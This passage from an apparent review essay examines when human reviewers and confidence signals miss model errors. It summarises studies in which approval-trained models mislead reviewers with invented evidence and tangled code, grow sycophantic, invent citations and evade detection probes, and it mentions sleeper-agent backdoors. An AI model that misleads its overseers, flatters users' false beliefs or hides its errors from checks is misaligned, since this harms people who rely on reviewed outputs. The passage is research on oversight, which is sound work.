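Carelessness does not explain the human errors. Later in the session, a second group of 70 people again saw some of the questions they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes, and some people gave reasons for their wrong answers. A reviewer who shares such a mistake with the model may therefore approve the model's answer even after a second look.

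More capable models made fewer of these errors. The Gemma model was right on 61% of the scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 on 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 87%. The more capable models' results also matched people's less closely. Their remaining errors may be less like people's, but a model that makes few errors also leaves little variation to compare with people's.

Models may also err more often where people are unsure of the answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a method for finding factors that influence a model's decisions but are not mentioned in its reasoning. The method uses AI judges to decide whether the reasoning cites a given factor. When checked against human labels, the judges had error rates between 3.8% and 10.1% on 79 cases that the annotators found clear, and between 23.8% and 47.6% on 21 cases where they were unsure. The sample is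 small, and some of the errors in the unclear cases may be faults in the labels, because annotators are less likely to label reliably when they are unsure.

### Where people succeed and models fail

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote short tasks that ordinary people should find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They then tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

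Before the final selection, four people attempted each of 315 tasks with only pen and paper. Their accuracy was 76% on mathematics and rule-following, 77% on reasoning and language, and 84% on vision. The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

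There was also no sign that the individual tasks people found harder were harder for the models. In the final set, the models were right 89% of the time on tasks that all four people had solved and 93% of the time on tasks that only three had solved.

These results depend on how the researchers chose the tasks, because they kept only those that looked easy for people and that at least one model had failed in a trial. The human and model averages also come from different sets of tasks, although the five models used during selection showed the same order of categories on all 315 tasks. The study therefore shows that strong models still make errors on tasks people find easy, but it can't show what share of their errors in ordinary work are of this kind.

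A confidence signal would probably miss some of these errors. Each model attempted every task six times, and about half of the shortfall in the paper's strictest measure of reliability came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts. If the wrong answers to such a task matched, agreement among the samples would be high. The wording of the answers often gave no warning either. Claude models expressed some doubt in 39% of the tasks they failed, Gemini models in 14% and OpenAI's models in 7%.

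People who did these tasks themselves would catch most such errors, so these errors are good candidates for the bottom-left cell of the table in the first section. A reviewer who only reads the model's answer, without solving the task, might miss them. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and "five mugs" looks as plausible as "four mugs" to a reviewer who hasn't counted them.

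Even this study includes evidence of a weakness that people and models may share. Three of the four people answered a question about an event that never happened by naming a real treaty. Some models likewise accepted a false premise, or gave the standard answer to a familiar riddle that the researchers had altered. Errors like these made up about 8% of the models' wrong answers.

### Why the correlations are modest

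Exams provide a more ordinary mix of questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions whose difficulty had been measured on real candidates by testing organisations, then estimated how difficult each question was for the models as a group.

| Test | Correlation between difficulty for people and for models | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
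|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% |

These correlations are low mainly because models now solve so many of the questions that people find hard, so it doesn't follow that models make errors people would notice. It is very rare for most models to fail a question that people find easy. Among the third of questions that were easiest for people, the share that most models failed was 1.3% in SAT mathematics, 0.4% in the Cambridge test and zero in the other two.

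When most models failed an examination question, candidates almost never found it easy. This is compatible with the results of Kelly and colleagues, who deliberately searched for exceptions and found most of them in pictures, which the examination questions did not use. Together, the findings suggest that the overlap between model and human errors depends on the type of work. A reviewer has an advantage in checking a model's reading of a photograph, but may not have the same advantage in checking its answer to a medical question.

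By contrast, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results in which language models scored children's short written answers, and observed no effect of a question's difficulty for human markers on how well the models did. Some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for models. However, all 890 results concern the same ten questions, so the analysis could have missed even a substantial relationship.

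### When confidence falls where people struggle

Confidence-triggered review depends instead on whether the model is less confident on the items that people find hard. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, examined this with data from Khan Academy, a non-profit education organisation. Students had explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot, and three experts independently decided whether each explanation met a given criterion. Three small models made the same 2,100 decisions and stated their confidence.

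The experts were unanimous on 90% of the decisions and split two to one on the rest. All three models were less confident on the split decisions. The difference was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average confidence was 91% where the experts agreed and 83% where they split. Its confidence also tended to be lower where the experts had taken longer to decide. Burleigh warns that this does not prove the model recognises ambiguity. Longer conversations, for example, might both lower its confidence and slow the experts.

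Whatever the cause, the relationship helps with flagging because models make more errors on ambiguous cases. A signal that drops on those cases can therefore be used to send many errors to review. Claude Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 over all the decisions, which is high for stated confidence.

It helps much less with correcting the errors, because the flagged cases are the ones on which experts themselves disagree. Burleigh used the experts' majority verdict as the reference answer. On a split decision, an expert picked at random is in the majority only two times in three. If the system flags a split decision and sends it to one expert, there is a one-in-three chance that the expert will contradict the reference answer, even if the model was right. A reviewer's correction is much more reliable on unanimous cases, but the system flags fewer of those. (Passing the flagged decisions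 to a larger model produced only moderate agreement with the experts.)

Claude Haiku's confidence was also less informative on split decisions, where its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.88 on unanimous ones. Its confidence could show that a decision was difficult without showing whether the model had decided correctly. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a two-to-one majority is a less certain reference answer than a unanimous one.

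The DeepMind raters were also less accurate on the sentences that the system flagged for human review. Their majority judgment was right on 71% of those sentences and about 82% of the rest. It was still more accurate than the model on the flagged sentences.

This is mostly good news about shared misses. If low confidence coincides with human difficulty, the errors that people would miss tend to be flagged, and the confident errors tend to be on items that people find easier. The earlier example of 100 errors would then be closer to the version in which reviewers accept 30 of the 60 flagged errors and none of the 40 confident ones. Reviewers would correct fewer errors in triggered review but find more when they audit the accepted outputs.

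Models also seem to agree less on items that people find difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from several sources, including 165 American crowd workers, for political and social texts. It measured disagreement by Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random for the same text differ. Disagreement among the crowd workers was 14 percentage points higher on the texts where the models agreed least than on those where the models agreed most.

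The good news depends partly on how the model performs on difficult items where it is still confident. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) provides limited evidence on this. A model and human annotators decided which of two stories was more like a third, and both rated their confidence. The model gave its highest rating in 69 cases and agreed with the annotators in 93% of them. Agreement in these cases was 97% where the annotators were most confident but only 67% where they were least confident. The model's confident disagreements were therefore more common on comparisons that people found hard, where a reviewer would be most likely to accept a wrong answer.

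There were about five such disagreements, far too few for an estimate. The DeepMind study has about 125 confident errors, and its raters have already judged all of them.

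## Training experiments on human approval

The studies above tested finished models, so they can't show whether training on human approval changed which errors people miss. Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after such training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison.

### Three rewards and two tasks

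Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an output. The true reward is whether the output is correct. The human reward is whether a reviewer with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic estimate of the human reward, used because having a person judge every output during training would cost too much. They train the model to increase the training reward and measure whether the true and human rewards also increase.

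One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models on this task. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier reading experiment. The other, more general one was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies.

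The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. They observed that their reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they based the training reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one reviewer's verdicts and another's.

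Both models had 7 billion parameters. The reading reviewers were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so these reviewers could only search the passage. The programming reviewers were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Reviewers did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

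| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. For every 100 such questions, reviewers with the task-specific model accepted 41 answers before training and 65 after it. The number of overlooked errors therefore rose as well as their share, which rules out the simplest form of the selection argument, where only the share rises.

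Reduced effort does not explain the change either. Nine of the ten programming reviewers became less accurate, even though the group spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

As a comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the true reward and had people review 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. On the reading task, the explanations from the model trained on the true reward were often unconvincing, and reviewers tended to answer that they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training alone, caused most of the larger rise in false acceptances.

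The reviewers' written reasons show that, before training, the reading model often supported a wrong answer with irrelevant quotations, or argued for one option and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who could not follow the code relied on tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout let reviewers find the error easily.

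### Missing text in the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind these results and found serious faults. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

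The model under training did not see the whole passage either, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it rated 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the cut version. They also repeated the original training and got models that chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The experiment's code cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense code, which would explain some of the tangled programs that reviewers struggled to read.

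Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They also trained the newer model with the text cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the fall in accuracy seems to have also depended on the older model or the smaller changes.

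This re-run tested only whether training improved correctness. Nobody showed the repaired model's answers to human reviewers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for the other reading setting or for programming. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products optimised for users' feedback. But they argue that the original experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters, and that its figures are probably inflated.

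The original researchers stand by their claim. They replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time cannot check a long passage either. They added that common training software also cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power may do the same. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since real raters often approve things they have not checked. It is a weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model, because raters' lack of time does not justify withholding the text that contains the answer.

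### What is left of the result

The human results are still valid. Reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models, so optimising against a poor imitation of human judgment can make errors harder to notice. But in the reading task, the model could seldom work out the answer and the reward model could not check it, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. The rises of about 24 points are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

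The programming result has held up better, since about two-thirds of the prompts reached the model complete. However, training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and the reviewers then checked its programs with a few easy tests of their own. A program that passes the training tests will often pass the reviewers' tests too. Reviewers with harder tests would probably have caught many of the errors they missed. This is a good reason to review a model's work with checks that differ from the ones used in training.

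Wen and colleagues recorded how confident the reviewers were but report no confidence signal for the models. In the repeated training, the model picked the same letter for 98% of questions, so it would almost certainly pick the same letter again if asked a question twice. Agreement between its answers would be close to 1.0 whether they were right or wrong. By that measure, nearly every reading error would be a confident error, and the ones reviewers accepted would be shared misses. A different signal, such as the token probability of the argument, might have given a different result. Faults in the code probably caused the fixed letter, so this example shows how training could defeat both human review and a confidence check, but it is not evidence that training usually does.

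### Confidence after training

The selection argument implies shared misses only if the model is also highly confident in the surviving errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by comparing five base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants developers made from them. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions, and an answer counted as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

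| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of the rise came from the assistants being more confident in all their answers, including the correct ones, and an operator could respond by raising the confidence threshold. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, so if the threshold stayed at 0.95, the accepted answers would be much less reliable. The chat format accounts for some of the difference. In a separate test, three assistants given the same plain prompts as their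 base models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as those models.

Asking the same question again would not expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each one, 68.4% of them gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the assistants. This drop may not be typical, because agreement among five samples still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia in the audit of Apple's model, which is also a trained assistant.

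Becoming an assistant involves several kinds of training, and only some of them use approval. Huang and colleagues looked at one that does, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is preferred. For each pair the quantity to minimise is

L = −ln σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, β a positive constant, and Δ how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. L keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, so training goes on widening the gap after the model already favours the preferred answer. Huang and colleagues argue that if the model has no knowledge of the fact in question, a wider gap adds certainty without adding knowledge.

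The researchers tested this by training Mistral-7B on the same preference data up to ten times. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a cap on the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy held steady. Preference training can therefore produce confident errors, at least when developers repeat it this many times. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would accept the errors the model became more confident in.

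Training on correct answers can damage confidence signals too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same benchmark tasks. Training it to imitate example answers gave an AUROC of 0.879 and an average gap of 0.034 between confidence and accuracy. Reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809 and a gap of 0.135, and direct preference optimisation had a similar effect. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers in mathematics. Before the resulting model began to reason, its confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32, which is worse than guessing. The figure for a model trained on worked solutions was 0.53. Poor calibration after training therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to please raters.

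The conversation format also affects how confident a model is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of the miscalibration to models assessing their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that an assistant is more confident in an answer when it appears as the assistant's own output than when the user supplies it. An operator who relies on stated confidence could try presenting the answer as somebody else's.

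Operators will probably have to measure all this themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them, and showed that RLHF made calibration worse.

### Errors the user already believes

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a more specific route from approval to shared misses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Let p be the chance that the model endorses the false belief before training and p′ the chance afterwards. In an idealised version of RLHF, their result can be rearranged as

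p′ / (1 − p′) = R × p / (1 − p).

R is the average of e^(βr) over the model's agreeing answers divided by the average over its correcting answers, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for it. Sycophancy grows if R is above 1.

If R is 9, training raises the rate at which a model endorses the false belief from 50% to 90%, or from 1% to about 8%. Training therefore has the largest effect on questions where the model was undecided, which are the questions that sample agreement would have flagged.

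If answers with agreement below 0.8 go to review, the undecided model's answer would have been reviewed before training, when its agreement was about 0.5. After training, agreement is about 0.9, so nobody checks the answer. The user also already believed the error. If that user is the reviewer, the signal and the reviewer now both miss an error that the signal used to flag. An outside expert who doesn't hold the belief could still catch it if an audit happened to include it.

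How often R exceeds 1 depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. This increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. Selecting for approval can therefore reduce shared misses on most questions and still create them on a large minority.

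Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but it fits the distinction Chandna and colleagues draw between feedback from users and from paid raters.

Reward models also predict human judgments imperfectly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing little else. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. On the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. An error that training has shaped to score well with a reward model may therefore put off a human reviewer. But reward models preferred the flattering answer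 about as often as people did.

### Invented citations and the failed probe

Training on human approval could plausibly lead models to invent citations, because an answer with references looks well supported to anyone who doesn't look them up. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the predictions before running any model. The study followed three model families through four stages: the base model, training on example answers, preference training and a final stage. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, in four wordings.

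On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that a response contained an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the rise came early. Across all the questions, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times those of the base model after training on example answers and 17 times after preference training, and they did not rise further in the final stage. The rate for base models is low partly because they seldom cite anything. In one model family, 5% of the base model's responses contained a citation, against 76% of the final model's.

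Naboulsi predicted that if reward was causing the models to invent citations, invented citations would increase fastest for obscure works, where real ones are hardest to produce. They did not, and when Naboulsi added three more models, the estimated increase was slightly smaller for obscure works. Asking for at least two references raised the chance of an invented one from 34% to 74% in the trained models, but a model that simply follows instructions would show the same pattern.

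A further test asked what a careless rater would reward. A simple classifier that saw only surface features of the citations preferred the final model's response to the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference almost vanished. A rater who counts references without checking them would therefore encourage the behaviour, though the study did not vary the reward and cannot show that any rater did. Naboulsi's own verdict is that reward hacking is possible but unproven. (An AI judge decided whether most of the citations were real. In a hand-checked sample it caught 78% of the invented ones.)

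The same study helps interpret a negative result from Wen and colleagues, who tried to detect the errors of their approval-trained programming model with a probe. Earlier researchers had developed the method to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write faulty code when a certain trigger appears. It computes a direction from the difference in a model's internal activity between answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", then measures where other outputs fall along that direction. The probe detected the sleeper agent's faulty programs with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it did about as well as guessing on the approval-trained model's errors, even after Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network to improve it.

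That failure might mean that the model's internal activity contains no trace of its errors, or only that the probe was trained to detect the wrong thing. Naboulsi tested two probes on real and invented citations, using an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations in answers to different questions scored 0.886, so the model's activity did contain a signal that the general probe failed to detect. A probe trained on the programming model's own wrong programs might likewise succeed where the earlier one failed.

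An operator with such a probe could use the hidden doubt described in the theory section. But training the probe requires errors that someone has already found.

### Claims that depart from the model's own estimate

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring a model's confidence and people's reactions together. They studied a shopping assistant before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. The assistant had information showing that a product had a feature, showing that it lacked the feature, or leaving this unclear. The user could see only the price.

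When the information didn't establish whether the feature was present, the assistant claimed that it was in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the information indicated that the feature was absent, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained assistant's replies the top rating.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model about each feature in a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability of its answer as its internal estimate. After training, the model's claims followed this estimate much less closely. The researchers conclude that the model's replies had stopped reflecting the facts, although the model had not become much more confused about them.

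Whether the gate catches these errors would then depend on which signal it uses. An operator who asked the model the separate question would often get a low probability and could flag the claim, but one who resampled the reply would often get the same false claim and let it through. The customer, who can't see the product's details, might accept the claim in either case. Liang and colleagues report the internal estimates, the ratings and the users' decisions separately, so the results do not show how many of the false claims people believed came with a high internal estimate.

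### The experiment that would fill the gap

No published experiment appears to record both a model's confidence and reviewers' verdicts on the same wrong outputs, before and after approval training. Without that, even a sound measurement of the rise in false acceptance leaves the overlap unknown. Suppose that half of the errors are flagged and half are not, both before and after training, and that the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, roughly as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Very different changes could lie behind it:

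| | Accepted, flagged errors | Accepted, unflagged errors | Accepted, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After, if all errors become more convincing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After, if only confident errors do | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| After, if only doubtful errors do | 70% | 30% | 50% |

To tell these apart, researchers could train one copy of a model on human approval and another on true correctness, giving both the model and the raters access to the full task. Programming tasks would work well because a large set of tests can identify wrong outputs without anyone having to judge them by reading. The researchers would record token probability, sample agreement and stated confidence for each output. Reviewers who had not supplied the training ratings would then judge a mix of outputs from all versions, including many correct ones, without knowing which version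 produced each output.

Training usually makes a model more confident overall, so a fixed confidence threshold would leave more errors unflagged even if the outputs' ranking by confidence stayed the same. A separate threshold for each version of the model avoids this if each is set to send the same share of outputs to review.

The study would have to be larger than Wen and colleagues', but not enormously so. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the rise for flagged errors and the rise for unflagged ones, it would need about 200 wrong outputs in each of four groups. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 130 hours for one comparison, or 270 if half of the outputs reviewers see are correct. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours.

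An easier first step would be to compute the token probabilities that the two models gave to the programs the reviewers have already judged. Because there are at most about 250 wrong programs, and the cut prompts could still affect the results, this could reveal only a large change in overlap.

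## Tests of whether a second model catches confident errors

Few studies have people check outputs that a model is confident about, because reviewers' time is expensive. A second AI model can check them all cheaply, so studies that use one as the reviewer can measure how often it repeats the first model's confident errors, which studies with human reviewers seldom do.

### How often a second model repeats the error

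*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to the question about human reviewers. It studied two "decision models", which choose among permitted answers and return a probability for each but write no text. The two were JEV, which also appeared in the audit of HaluEval labels, and Decider, from the AI company Perplexity. Each made 5,003 grading decisions, such as rating the grammar of a learner's essay, on material from nine collections that people had already graded. Seven collections mostly used a scale with several levels, and two used yes-or-no verdicts. Three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek graded the same material without seeing the decision models' answers.

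The researchers took a decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven scale collections, 84 in all. They then counted how many of the language models' 252 verdicts matched the decision model's wrong answer. They also took 12 confident errors from HealthBench, a yes-or-no collection in which physicians had graded chatbots' replies about health.

| Confident errors | Verdicts | Repeated the error | Expected if independent |
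|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, seven scale collections | 252 | 242 (96.0%) | 126.7 (50.3%) |
| Decider, seven scale collections | 252 | 218 (86.5%) | 120.7 (47.9%) |
| JEV, HealthBench | 36 | 32 (88.9%) | 10.0 (27.8%) |
| Decider, HealthBench | 36 | 16 (44.4%) | 8.9 (24.8%) |

The last column allows for habits that the models share. Two strict graders will often give the same low grade by coincidence. Suppose JEV puts an essay's grammar at level 1 and the human label is level 2. The researchers look at all the other essays whose grammar people put at level 2 and count how often Google's model gave those a 1. If it did so for 40% of them, this error adds 0.4 to the expected number of repeats. In symbols, the expected number is

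E = Σ P_j(w | c, l),

where the sum runs over every error and every judge j, w is the decision model's wrong answer, c the criterion, l the human label, and P_j the judge's rate of giving that answer to other items with the same criterion and label.

The repeats beyond this number depend on the particular items. To compare cases with different baselines, one can divide the excess by the largest excess possible:

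(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

This measure is 0 if the two models' errors are independent and 1 if the second model repeats every error. The calculated value is 0.92 for JEV and 0.74 for Decider on the scale collections.

Decider's figure would be higher without the learners' essays. On those essays, the language models gave the same answer as Decider in 16 of 36 verdicts, slightly fewer than expected. All 36 verdicts were wrong, and the 20 that differed from Decider's were even further below the human grade. Disagreement would therefore have flagged those errors but not supplied the right grade.

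These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, whose probe on a second model worked because different models seldom share self-consistent errors. The answer format may explain much of the difference. Two models that are both wrong are more likely to agree by chance on a three-level scale, which has only two wrong answers, than on a factual question, which has many.

### More overlap at higher confidence

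Rao and Callison-Burch also examined all of JEV's errors, grouped by confidence. These are the results for HelpSteer2, a collection of AI assistants' replies:

| JEV's confidence | Errors | Repeated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 24 | 28% | 13% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 72 | 45% | 22% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 38 | 66% | 27% |
| 0.75 or above | 47 | 89% | 41% |

The expected share rises too, so general habits explain part of the trend. But the gap between the columns also widens, and on all seven scale collections it was widest in the top band. For this kind of reviewer, a single error rate after review is not enough for Lonkar's cost rule, because the second model does worst on the errors that the first model's confidence signal fails to flag.

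### Small gains from a second opinion

The overlap limits what an operator gains by passing uncertain items to a second model. On those items the system uses the second model's answer, so it can only differ from the second model on the items that the first model keeps. Therefore

system's accuracy − second model's accuracy = s(a₁ − a₂),

where s is the share of items kept, and a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies on them.

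On HealthBench, for example, JEV kept 270 of 406 decisions. On those 270, JEV alone was right 18 times and Google's model alone was right 10 times, a net gain of 8 decisions in 406, or 2.0 percentage points.

Across all the tests that started with JEV and used inexpensive second models, the best system beat the most accurate single judge by 2.7 points. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same items they used for scoring. With more expensive second models, the largest gain was 3.7 points over the best judge in that comparison, but only 1.7 over the best judge at either price. Systems that started with Decider gained at most 1.7 points with the inexpensive models, mainly because Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine collections.

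Repeated errors are better evidence of overlap than a small gain, which does not prove it by itself. In the DeepMind study, deferring to people added only 1.6 points even though the measured overlap was mild. A vote among the three language models repeated 82 of JEV's 84 confident errors, gave a different wrong grade on another, and would have corrected only one.

A system that started with either decision model still roughly matched the best inexpensive language model on most of the nine collections, at less than half the cost.

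### Whose errors are they?

On every scale collection, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The measure of agreement is a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large differences more heavily. On HelpSteer2, JEV and the language models averaged 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels. This suggests that models miss different errors than people do, but Rao and Callison-Burch give two other possible explanations.

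The human raters may have followed conventions that the models never saw. Two collections of chat replies used identical wording for how engaging a reply was. In the first, people gave the top level in 59% of ratings, and JEV and the language models averaged about a level too low. In the second, people gave the top level in 35% of ratings, and the models' ratings were close to theirs. Adding one level to every model verdict in the first collection would have raised each model's accuracy from at most 27% to at least 69%. The raters in the first collection may have judged each reply relative to the rest of the collection. A person given only the wording might make the same "error" as the models, but nobody has tested this.

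The labels may also be doubtful. In the collections with several raters per item, the raters disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. On three of the essays, one trained rater gave level 1 and the other level 2. The researchers rounded the average up to 2, so JEV's answer of 1 counted as an error even though one rater had also given a 1.

Human raters sometimes missed errors that the models caught. Two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. All three language models caught the false claim, but their lower grades counted as errors.

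On HealthBench, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of JEV's 12 confident errors, yet the language models repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. A physician would probably have caught errors that a second model missed.

People supplied the labels in all of these collections, so the collections can't be used to find errors that people and models share. It also means that the raters as a group did not make the 84 errors. If the labels are right, these errors belong in the left-hand column of the first section's table, and an operator who replaced such raters with a second model would no longer catch most of them.

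### Whether better models make more similar errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models sharing a developer.

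Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of the same form as the excess above:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks according to its own probabilities. c_exp is the same chance for two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

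Similarity also affects how models judge each other. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded answers to open-ended questions without seeing reference answers. It scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). With accuracy held constant, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves.

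Wrong reference answers, which made JEV and GPT-6 appear to share errors on HaluEval, could also explain some of the rise in agreement between models as accuracy increases. Suppose 2% of reference answers are wrong on four-option questions, and two models' real errors are independent. Models that are right 60% of the time would give the same answer on 35% of the questions both appeared to get wrong, and models that are right 90% of the time would do so on 68%. Goel and colleagues' measure would rise less, from 0.01 to 0.14. Neither study shows how much of its trend comes from wrong reference answers.

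A tempting wrong option has a similar effect, because both studies calculate their chance levels as if all wrong options were equally attractive. Students also favour some wrong options over others, so models that agree on those options may be making the same mistake as people.

### Accuracy and independence

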